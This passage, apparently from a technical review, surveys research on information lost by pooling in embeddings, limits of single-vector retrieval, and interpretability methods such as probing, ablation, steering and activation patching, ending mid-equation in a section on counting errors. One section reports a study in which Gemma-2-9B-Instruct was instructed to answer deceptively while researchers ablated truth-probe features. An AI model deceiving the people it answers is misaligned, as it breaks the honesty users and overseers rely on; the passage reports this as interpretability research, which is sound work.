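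Results on ordinary chemistry tasks were mixed. In predicting whether molecules inhibit HIV, adding the new readout to sum pooling raised the score from 0.71 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. On ZINC, a benchmark for predicting a numerical property of molecules, plain sum pooling had the lowest error, at 0.38. The new readout had an error of 0.61 on its own and 0.40 combined with sum pooling.

The theorem also allows a way to avoid this loss, which is to apply a nonlinear map to each state before pooling. The 2017 Deep Sets result, which Talhi and colleagues discuss, shows that under mild conditions every order-invariant function has the form ρ(Σ φ(x)), where φ transforms each state separately and ρ transforms the sum. If φ turns each value x into the pair (x, x²), the mean is (3, 11.7) for (1, 5, 3) and (3, 9) for (3, 3, 3), so the means now differ. Adding x³ makes all three values recoverable,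 though not their order. To keep the order as well, φ can multiply each value by its position, which gives sums of 20 for (1, 5, 3) and 16 for (5, 1, 3).

A transformer's layers run before the pooling step and can learn to do something similar. A mean-pooled vector may therefore contain a good deal of information about a text's order and details, if training rewarded encoding it. However, recovering three arbitrary values took three averages, and a pooled vector has no more coordinates than a single token's state.

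*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (Santoso, Fadil and colleagues, 2026) compares pooled and unpooled readouts of the same text models. The models turn a misspelled text into a sequence of states, and the test was to find the matching clean text among 40,000. For one model, comparing mean states found the right text 74% of the time, while comparing states at 16 evenly spaced points along the text found it 97% of the time. For another model, which was also trained to spread out its mean vectors, the figures were 98% and 99%. The amount of information lost by averaging therefore depends heavily on training.

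### How much can one vector per document distinguish?

Many search engines store one vector for each document, turn each query into a vector, and return the k documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions these vectors need so that every possible set of k documents is the result of some query.

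In the current version of their theorem, all vectors have length 1, and every relevant document has to score at least 2γ above every irrelevant one. Take two different sets of documents, S and T, with document i only in S and document j only in T. The query for S has to score i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T has to score j at least 2γ above i. This is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. A sphere in d dimensions has room for a limited number of points that far from one another, so with n documents

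(n choose k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and hence d ≥ log(n choose k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, this requires at least 12 dimensions for sets of two and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test real models. It contains 50,000 short documents, each listing fewer than 50 things that a person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?". Each query has two correct documents. All the correct documents come from a group of 46, a size chosen because it is the smallest that forms enough pairs (1,035) to give each query its own.

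The best embedding models of 2025 had trouble finding even 20% of the correct documents within their top 100 results. On the reduced collection of 46 documents, the best model still placed fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two. BM25, a decades-old method that matches keywords, was nearly perfect on the full dataset, but its score on the small collection fell by 89% when synonyms replaced the liked things. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 documents and all the queries at once, answered every query correctly.

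So the task is easy for a system that doesn't have to compress each document into one vector. But Weller and colleagues' results suggest that the embedding models don't fail for lack of dimensions. When they skipped the language model and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents, and the models they tested have 1,024 to 4,096.

Several later papers pressed this objection. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, pointed out that 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough if any gap between scores will do, which makes five for LIMIT. The construction is simple. Number the documents and give document j the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). If the correct documents are 3 and 7, use the coefficients of the polynomial

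−(x − 2.5)(x − 3.5)(x − 6.5)(x − 7.5)

as the query vector. The dot product with document j's vector is the value of this polynomial at j, which is positive only at 3 and 7. But it is about 4 at those two documents and about −6 × 10¹⁸ at document 50,000, so no real system could use these vectors. This is why the gap matters. The 2025 version of Weller and colleagues' paper used a measure of dimension that ignores its size.

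Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that usable gaps don't require many dimensions either. The largest possible gap for all sets of k documents is about 1/√k, however many dimensions the vectors have. Vectors can come close to that limit once the number of dimensions is roughly proportional to k log n, where n is the size of the collection, so the number needed grows very slowly as the collection grows. The limit also weakens the most alarming figures in the original paper. The figure of 3,296 dimensions for sets of 1,000 documents assumes a gap of 0.2, but the largest possible gap for sets of that size is about 0.03.

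In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) took document vectors from existing models and searched directly for the best query vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, the vectors they found retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents. The models' own query vectors rarely retrieved more than 50%. After further training on LIMIT, one model retrieved every correct document for its training queries but only 7% for new ones, although it had seen all the correct documents in training.

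Wikum and colleagues conclude that learning to produce the right query vector is the difficult part. They also constructed an artificial task where a small network could answer every query, but any method that learns only from averages over the training data would need exponentially many averages to do better than guessing.

However, the search for ideal query vectors is weak evidence about what the document vectors contain. The search uses the correct answers, and in hundreds of dimensions it is easy to find a vector that singles out two given documents, even if their vectors are random. The results therefore rule out a shortage of dimensions on these datasets, but they don't show whether pooling erased the list of things each person likes.

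Pooling could hurt retrieval by diluting each item's contribution to the vector. Suppose each liked thing has its own direction at right angles to the others, and a document's vector is the sum of its 48 directions, rescaled to length 1. A query for one of them then scores 1/√48, or about 0.14. The same query scores 1 in a multi-vector model, which keeps a separate vector for each token, compares each query token with all of them and counts only the best match. This is maximum pooling, applied after the query is known. S and colleagues calculated, in a simplified model, how often an irrelevant document outscores a relevant one by chance. To keep this rate constant as documents get longer, a single-vector model needs dimensions in proportion to document length, while a multi-vector model needs them in proportion to the logarithm of the length.

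In their experiments, further training on LIMIT raised the share of correct documents in the top ten from about 1% to 40% for a single-vector model and from 40% to 98% for a multi-vector model. The single-vector model also lost 40% of its performance on an ordinary search benchmark, while the multi-vector model lost about 1%. So unfamiliar data explains part of the original failure, but using a single vector still hurt performance. Wikum and colleagues' multi-vector model likewise found 99.8% of the correct documents for new queries.

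In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) prove that for one family of search tasks, single vectors have to grow exponentially with the size of the task, while multi-vector representations grow only polynomially. As *NeoMME* (2026) cautions, such constructions don't establish that multi-vector search is better on every task. Multi-vector search also needs storage that grows with the number of tokens.

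### Different texts, same last state

A next-token language model uses last-position pooling, so the final state has to contain everything the model needs from the preceding text. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proved that some pairs of different inputs produce last-position states that are arbitrarily close together. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so these states can become identical, and the model then has to respond to both inputs in the same way. The paper linked this to errors in counting and copying.

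A simplified example shows why counting is vulnerable. Suppose an attention step averages over a text that contains one marker with the value 0 and many copies of a word with the value 1. The average is 1,000/1,001 with 1,000 copies and 1,001/1,002 with 1,001 copies, a difference of about one millionth. A common 16-bit format spaces numbers just below 1 about 0.004 apart, so it stores the same value for both.

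The proof concerns particular inputs and doesn't imply that final states generally retain little of a text. Nazir and colleagues' reconstruction of hidden prompts shows that these states can retain a lot. A model that gives a wrong count may also still have the right number, because models can hold counts at positions that the unembedding doesn't read.

### Lost, or held at another position?

Santoso and colleagues give an example that distinguishes discarded information from information stored in the wrong place. A text consists of two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The encoder stores the second bit at position 1 and the first bit at position 2. A local readout has to predict each bit from the state at the same position, so it does no better than guessing. A readout with access to both positions can swap the bits and recover the text perfectly. If the encoder had discarded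 the bits, no readout could recover them.

Suppose a sequence consists of two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The sequence contains two bits of information, and each pooling rule keeps only some of it. The mean keeps 1.5 bits on average, because the sequence is ambiguous only when the mean is 0.5, which doesn't show which bit was the 1. The last position keeps one bit, and the maximum keeps about 0.8.

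Santoso and colleagues also express the distinction as an equation. The error of the best possible local readouts, measured in bits, is the sum of three parts: the uncertainty about the text that remains even with access to every position, the dependence between tokens that separate predictions miss, and the information held at other positions. In the swapped example, the first two are zero and the third is two bits. Only the first can include information that the encoder destroyed, so a large local error on its own doesn't show that the encoder destroyed any.

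It can be hard to tell whether information is gone. Santoso and colleagues trained one model to give the clean and misspelled versions of a text similar states. When they compared these states to identify clean texts, they succeeded less than 1% of the time. After they subtracted the average state that all texts had in common, they succeeded every time, so the information had been present but hidden by a large shared component. With misspelled texts, the same correction raised the success rate only from 0.75% to 1.58%. The model may have lost the information, or the comparison may still have been the wrong way to extract it.

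## How can one tell whether decoded information is used?

A probe that recovers a fact from a model's hidden states may have computed the fact itself from other information in those states. It may instead rely on something that tends to accompany the fact, such as a word that appears mostly in true sentences. Even if the hidden states do represent the fact, later layers may not use it. Researchers need to distinguish these cases before they can interpret, for example, a correct answer that a probe finds and the model doesn't give.

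### Is the probe doing the work?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, for which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe could succeed at this task only by memorizing each word's tag.

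A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's high score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because it did almost as well on random labels. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

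*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task hardly resembles language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also shows that control scores drop substantially when the hidden states come from a model with random weights. A high control score may therefore mean that the hidden states make words easy to identify, rather than that the probe is too powerful.

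Researchers can also design a control to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted success or failure from a hidden state, but they could have scored well using only the state's position in the text and the usual success rate at that position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

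Another option is to measure how well a classifier can predict the model's behavior without any hidden states. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a system prompt that conflicted with the user's request, for example by asking for a different output format. Just before the model answered, a linear probe predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy. A classifier that used only the type of conflict and the phrasing of the instructions reached 80%. The hidden state therefore added 17 points over this baseline, compared with 47 points over chance.

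### Does behavior vary with the information?

The next step is to check whether the model or animal behaves differently when the decoded information differs. Neuroscientists measure this with intersection information, the part of the information about a stimulus in neural activity that also informs the animal's choice. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the measure.

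Let S be the stimulus, R the recorded activity and C the choice. The mutual information I(S:R) is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about S. Intersection information is

I_II(S; R; C) = min{ SI(C : {S; R}), SI(S : {R; C}) }.

The first term is the information about the choice that the stimulus and the activity share. The second is the information about the stimulus that the activity and the choice share. The result cannot exceed I(S:R), I(R:C) or I(S:C).

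For example, suppose an animal sees one of two equally likely images. Neuron 1 fires exactly when the image is a circle. Neuron 2 fires at random in half the trials, and the animal presses the left lever exactly when neuron 2 fires. Together, the two neurons carry one bit about the image and one bit about the choice. But the choice is unrelated to the image, so I(S:C) and the intersection information are both zero.

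Now suppose the animal chooses correctly in 75% of trials, with errors equally common for both images. Then I(S:C) is about 0.19 bits. Neuron 1 still carries one bit about the image, but its intersection information is only about 0.19 bits. Its intersection information would be one bit if the animal always chose correctly.

Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *MINT*, applied the measure to neurons in the auditory cortex of mice that were telling tones apart. In single neurons, intersection information was about 90% of the information about the tone, and the gap widened in larger groups. About 23 neurons seemed enough to explain how well the mice performed when counting all the information about the tone, but it took about 34 when counting only intersection information.

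Intersection information is still a correlational measure. Suppose neuron 1 fires in exactly the same trials as a second neuron, and only the second connects to the muscles. Both neurons then have the same intersection information, although silencing neuron 1 would change nothing. A low value is more informative, since it counts against the idea that the neuron guides the choice on its own. But a neuron that matters only in combination with others can also have a value of zero.

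A correlation between decoded information and behavior may also come from other features of the input. People gamble differently depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is still on paper or has been settled. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B matched scenarios that differed in this respect and took the average difference between the model's hidden states at layer 18. The resulting direction also separated the two kinds of scenario in new prompts.

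Prompts whose states lay further along the direction led to larger bets, by 84 Swiss francs per standard deviation on a scale from 1 to 1,000. After Walsh and Barkett accounted for the topic, the amounts and other features of the prompts, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the correlation with the bet was only 0.07.

### What happens when researchers remove the information?

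If a model uses some information, removing it should change the model's behavior. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from the final hidden states, then removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes on what was left until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

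| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word accuracy, originally about 94%, far more than removing random directions did. Removing information about where phrases start did not lower it, although a probe could identify phrase starts 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the drop in word accuracy, though six is a very small sample.

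The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret. BERT's states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30, and the random control did nearly as badly. When the researchers supplied the correct labels again and retrained the output step, word accuracy recovered to 97% for parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also erased other information.

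The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the test. For the results in the table, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When that word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

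Many studies remove only the direction that their probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, showed why this often fails. If a state stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, removing that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second. Jiang tested networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In one small transformer, removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy on the task by close to a third, yet a newly trained probe still recovered the nesting depth perfectly.

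A large drop in accuracy after removing a direction shows that the model was sensitive to that direction, but not that it had lost the information. A drop near zero shows even less, since removing a single direction from one pretrained model lowered accuracy by 0.02%, while removing every direction that a linear probe could use destroyed almost all of it. Even removing all of those directions can leave information stored in a nonlinear form.

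### Which parts of a truth probe matter?

A probe's direction can combine parts the model uses with parts it doesn't use. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated the two in a probe for the truth of factual statements in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and looked at whether it labeled each statement "True" or "False". A sparse autoencoder split the hidden state at layer 20 into 16,384 learned features.

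The researchers ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly a small change in it would affect the gap between the logits of "True" and "False". The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features, though that is more than the two or three expected by chance. The researchers then removed sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped.

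Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output much more than removing the shared ones did. The difference in flipped answers was smaller when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other: 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

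The paper's title suggests a sharper split than its results support. Removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so this probe did find something that affects behavior. Choosing 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's output, rather than by alignment alone, flipped 17.6%. The probe was therefore a reasonable guide once the researchers accounted for how active each feature was.

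The flips also didn't make the model more honest. In one test of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features affect which word the model outputs, but this experiment on one model and one layer doesn't show that they control whether the model is honest.

### Can adding the information change behavior?

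In steering, researchers add a direction to the hidden state, rather than remove one, and see whether behavior changes as predicted. Balp-Straffon's group tried this on four of their conflicts between system prompt and user. Without steering, Llama followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its coherent answers. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 15.6%. Adding the average of four probe directions, one trained on each conflict, raised it to 53.0%.

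A direction that decodes a signal well can be useless for steering. Suppose one coordinate holds a signal plus noise, s + n, and another holds only the noise, n. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second from the first and recovers s exactly. But if the next layer adds the two coordinates, steering along (1, −1) has no effect, because the changes cancel. Changing s itself moves the state along (1, 0), which does affect the sum.

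This may explain part of the result in Llama, where different methods found nearly perpendicular directions that all separated the outcomes. It can't explain the whole result, since the successful direction was an average of probe directions. Even that direction failed in two of the eight combinations of conflict and side.

If Balp-Straffon and colleagues had tried only the best-separating direction, they might have concluded that the model doesn't use the information. The same caution applies to Walsh and Barkett's results, which measured how Gemma's bets changed when they steered its state towards "settled" or "on paper". The median change was zero at every strength. The average bet rose slightly both ways, by 7 francs towards "settled" and 12 francs towards "on paper" at equal strength.

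As a check, Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether each gain or loss was settled. Strong steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%. Because the steering barely changed these answers, it is a poor test of whether the distinction affects the model's bets. About a quarter of the prompts also gave no usable comparison, partly because the answers did not follow the required format.

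In other cases, decoding and steering agree. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) studied what controls the output language of seven models with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each layer, Srivastav collected hidden states from parallel sentences in two languages and found the main direction of variation that best separated the languages. In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding this direction at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in English output from almost zero to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random change of the same size.

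That experiment pushed the state five times as far as the average difference between the languages. Such a large push can put a model in a state it never reaches on its own, in which case its response is weak evidence of how it normally works. But in the same model, a push of the normal size at layer 20 switched Spanish output completely to Chinese, which is better evidence that the direction plays a role when the model runs normally.

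The model also kept most of its abilities. With moderate steering towards Chinese, it reasoned in Chinese on 98% of 200 science questions and answered 80.5% correctly, compared with 92% without steering. Much of the drop came from badly formatted answers. With stronger steering, the model gave no valid answers.

Removing the direction had a less consistent effect. When the model was writing Chinese, removing it in the early and middle layers changed little, but removing it at the final layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%. Srivastav doesn't claim that the direction is strictly necessary, and the model probably stores the language in other directions too.

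### Swapping a value between two inputs

Steering requires choosing how far to push. Swapping, also called activation patching, avoids that choice by taking the value from another input. Researchers run a model on "The Colosseum is in", replace part of its hidden state with the corresponding part from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and check whether it answers "Paris". Swaps made with the Jacobian lens, which finds directions by their average effect on later outputs, follow the same logic.

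Researchers often use distributed alignment search to find which part to swap. This method trains a direction or subspace until swapping it produces the desired answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction found this way can change the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use.

They illustrated this with a tiny network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first also holds x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

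For x = 1 the hidden state is (1, 0, 1), and for x = 5 it is (5, 0, 5). Swapping the x = 5 value into the x = 1 state along only the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network had copied the new number, but the third unit still holds 1. The output changed because the swap turned the difference in the first unit into activity in the second.

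Makelov's group found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model completed sentences like "Anna and Tom were cooking, and Tom passed the salt to", where the answer is "Anna". The researchers looked for a direction that encodes which name came first. Swapping one learned direction in layer 8's feed-forward network cut the correct name's lead over the other name by 46.7%. Swapping all 3,072 hidden units, which include that direction, increased the lead by 8%.

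At least 2,304 of those 3,072 dimensions lie in the null space of the matrix that carries them back to the residual stream. When the researchers removed the null-space part of their direction and swapped the rest, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. By contrast, swapping one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed 74.8% of the answers, and swapping the whole state there changed 54.8%.

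In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) obtained similar scores in GPT-2 but rejected the word "illusion". The swap in the feed-forward network changed the predicted name in only about 4% of cases, which they considered a failure to find anything. Makelov's group had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several components contribute to the answer and three effects of that size would together change it.

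Wu's group also argued that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the toy network, even the direction of the third unit has a null-space part. Removing that part turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the swap then gives 1.8 instead of 5. If the shortened vector is rescaled to length 1, the swap gives 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test can't tell the two apart in this network.

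Wu and colleagues argue that hidden states naturally vary in null-space directions, so a successful swap should not be dismissed for involving such variation. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in the toy network are partly arbitrary, because rotating the hidden units can exchange their roles. Their stronger evidence is that swapping all 3,072 units in GPT-2 failed. Two parts that both carry the name order and cancel each other out could explain this failure, but Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that such pairs exist in every layer where the method would find them.

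*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general explanation that doesn't require a dormant pathway. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposite effect. If the effects added up exactly in GPT-2, the rest of the feed-forward layer would have had an opposite effect of about 55 points, the difference between 46.7% and −8%.

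The size of the excess depends largely on how researchers train the direction. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one direction trained this way in the final hidden state shifted the model's judgment of a movie review three times as far as swapping the entire state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the full swap, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

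They recommend comparing every learned swap with a swap of the whole state at the same place, which requires no training. By this standard, even the effect of the successful direction in GPT-2's residual stream was somewhat inflated, since swapping it reduced the correct name's lead by 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole state. The comparison is limited when the swap covers only one position, because the output can still draw on the others. For two versions of a movie review that differed in two words, swapping the states at either word alone moved the answer only about half as far as swapping the whole layer.

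## Why do models give wrong answers when the right one can be decoded?

Suppose a passage mentions three cats, a probe recovers the number 3 from a model's hidden states, and the model answers 5. If the probe didn't simply work out the number itself, at least four things could have gone wrong:

- The final hidden state holds the count in directions that don't affect the digits' scores relative to each other.
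- The count raises the score of "3", but something else raises the score of "5" more.
- The count sits at positions that the unembedding doesn't read, or the model is about to write other words before the number.
- The model has the count but can't match it to the answer format, for example when each option describes a number in an unfamiliar way.

Several studies from 2026 give evidence for these causes, mostly in open models much smaller than the leading ones.

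### Counts that the digit rows miss

In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen3-8B passages about animals, followed by questions like "How many cats are in the passage? Answer with just the number." Other animals, such as dogs, served as distractors. When only the digits 1 to 9 were possible answers, the model chose the right one 13.7% of the time, little better than the 11.1% expected from guessing.

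Linear probes did far better. At nearly every layer, their estimates had an R² above 0.99, meaning they explained more than 99% of the variation in the count. Rounding a probe's estimate to the nearest whole number gave the right answer 98.7% of the time.

Garcia then measured the cosine of the angle between the probes' directions and the unembedding's rows for number tokens. The cosine is 1 or −1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its absolute value averaged 0.016 and never exceeded 0.032 at any layer. Mistral-7B and Pythia-410M showed the same pattern. Garcia concludes that the models encode the count in a direction that the digit logits don't reflect.

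Garcia tested this explanation with two repairs. The first retrained only the unembedding rows for the digits 1 to 9, which hold 36,864 of the model's 8 billion parameters, and left every hidden state unchanged. The second left the unembedding unchanged and adapted the attention layers with LoRA, which trains small additions to existing weight matrices. For comparison, Garcia also forced the model to write the probe's rounded estimate.

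| Change to Qwen3-8B | Correct when only digits are allowed | Correct in free generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Nine output rows retrained | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Attention adapted | 96.0% | 83.1% |
| Probe's estimate written as the answer | 98.7% | 96.0% |

The figure of 83.1% comes from a mix of animal counting, letter counting and addition. With animal counting alone, the adapted model reached 94.5% to 97.0%.

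The retrained rows read the same final states as the original ones, so the rise from 13.7% to 60.7% shows that these states contained information about the count that the original rows did not extract. In free generation, however, the model with retrained rows wrote no digit within its first eight tokens.

### Does the angle explain the errors?

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the average absolute cosine between two of them is about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.0125 for the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B. The count directions were about as close to the digit rows as random directions would be, so the small cosines show no special connection between the count and those rows. A probe for the token the model was about to write had a cosine of 0.115, so the model does align some information with its output rows.

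A readout doesn't need a large cosine to use a count. Suppose the state contains a count n along one direction, and the logit of digit k is

ℓ_k = kn − k²/2.

For n = 3, the digits 2, 3 and 4 get logits of 4, 4.5 and 4, so the model picks 3. This works because the digits' rows differ in equal steps along the count direction, and only differences between rows affect the choice. Each row can still point almost entirely in other directions if the state's component along the count direction is large enough.

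Garcia's own results suggest that a model can count correctly even when the cosine is tiny. In one test, retraining the digit rows on counting prompts raised accuracy from 24.5% to 51.5%, but the cosine rose only from 0.007 to 0.028, still below the 0.032 that supposedly blocks the count. When the prompts described objects in more natural sentences, the unmodified model answered 88.7% correctly with an average cosine of 0.015. Since the angle is about the same when the model answers correctly, it can't be the cause of the wrong answers.

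There may not be a single count direction for the digit rows to align with. The probe directions for natural and artificial prompts have a cosine similarity of only 0.11. Digit rows retrained on natural prompts scored 18.0% on artificial ones, slightly below the 20.7% before retraining.

### Losses before the readout

The main probes used the average of the hidden states at the animals' positions. The unembedding doesn't read those positions when it produces the answer. Averaging over them also gives the probe information about where the animals are, which the model has to compute. The R² was already 0.977 at the first layer tested, before the model can have done much counting, so the probe may have partly computed the count from simpler cues.

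Garcia also trained probes on the last position alone, and from the third layer on, these did about as well. So information about the count reaches the position where the model produces its answer, but more than 30 later layers still have to preserve it.

Some precision seems to be lost before the last layer, where the probe's R² was 0.974. If the counts from 1 to 9 are equally common and the probe's errors follow a normal distribution, about 77% of its estimates round to the right number. After Garcia adapted the attention layers, the R² rose to 0.998, at which nearly all estimates round correctly. By this rough calculation, more than half of the gap between the retrained rows (60.7%) and the best probe (98.7%) comes from the layers before the readout.

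The model may also have been about to write something else before the number. When any token was allowed, a space, line break or punctuation mark ranked first in all 600 test prompts, and longer outputs often began with phrases like "Let's see, I need to count". In a chat format that let the model reason first, it was right only 22% of the time at the first token but 91% at the end. Tripling the length of the digit rows, which favors digits over other tokens without changing how the digits rank against each other, raised first-token accuracy from 0% to 26.5%, the same as when only digits were allowed in the same test.

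This makes the 0% in free generation weaker evidence than it looks. Garcia trained another version of the nine rows to outrank the other tokens, and with it the top-ranked token in the whole vocabulary was correct 60.3% of the time. Greedy decoding outputs the top-ranked token, so this version should do about as well in free generation, but Garcia doesn't report testing it there.

The results don't show that attention is the place to intervene either. In a smaller comparison, adapting only the feed-forward networks gave 96.0% in free generation, while adapting the same attention matrices as before gave 63.5%. Garcia prefers the attention repair because the logit lens ranks the correct digit much higher after it. But in the unmodified model, the lens disagreed with the model's own logits. It ranked the correct digit around 55,000th at the last layer, while the logits ranked it between 9th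 and 93rd on average, depending on the count. The lens was probably not reading the state that the unembedding receives.

Counting may fail in other ways. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) cites evidence that certain formats cause late feed-forward layers to overwrite the count for lists of repeated tokens. It also reports that wrong answers cluster on particular numbers, which differ between model families. That looks more like a bias toward certain answers than a complete failure to pick up the count.

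### A biased choice or a missing signal?

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, designed a test that separates these two problems. Five models received recordings of actors and chose the speaker's emotion from four lettered options. The researchers compared each model's answer with the predictions of two classifiers at the same token position. One was the best linear rule they could fit to the differences between the four option logits, and the other was a linear probe on the whole final hidden state.

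If the better rule on the logits closes the gap, the logits contained the right answer and the model failed to select it. If only the probe closes the gap, the information never reached the option logits. On one set of recordings, Qwen2-Audio answered 70% correctly, while the better rule got 90% and the probe 96%, so most of its loss came from how it chose among the options. For Phi-4-MM, the figures were 28%, 35% and 72%, so most of its loss came from information missing from the option logits. Both kinds of loss appeared in all ten combinations of model and recordings.

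A model's bias toward one option is easy to correct, even without knowing the right answers. Suppose each option is right equally often, but a model gives A an average probability of 1/2 and the other three options 1/6 each. Lowering A's logit by ln 3 ≈ 1.1 relative to the others removes the average preference. This kind of correction raised accuracy in all ten combinations, by 1 to 14 percentage points.

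Information outside the option logits had much less effect on the answer. Peng and Nuchged took pairs of recordings in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions, and swapped parts of their hidden states at an intermediate layer. Swapping the part along the four option rows changed the answer up to 36 percentage points more often than swapping four random directions. When they instead swapped the four directions outside the option rows that best revealed the emotion, the increase was at most 2.1 points. So a probe can find emotion information there that the model barely uses, although this test could have missed information spread over more than four directions.

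For one combination, the researchers also swapped these outside directions at other layers. At layer 20, the swap moved the option logits toward the new emotion, but usually not far enough to change which option ranked highest.

### When the right answer is a few logits short

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied this problem in factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book. They asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 questions each. The prompt included three sample questions with answers, so the models started directly with the answer. This largely avoids the timing problem of the counting study.

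The paper counts a right answer as readable if its first token scores higher in the middle layers than each of up to eight decoys, which are answers to other questions of the same kind. It counts the answer as written if that token ranks first in the final logits among tokens that contain a letter or digit.

When the models failed to write the right token, each of three decoding methods recovered it in less than half of cases. The logit lens recovered it in 23% to 42% of failures, and a trained probe in 27% to 31%. A probe trained on random labels was right in 10% to 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine candidates. The third method, which translates each layer's state into the form of the last layer's before applying the unembedding, recovered the right token in 33% to 43%. All three methods recovered it in only 10% to 16% of failures.

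The selection margin measures how far a right answer is from being written. It is

M = ℓ_a − ℓ_b,

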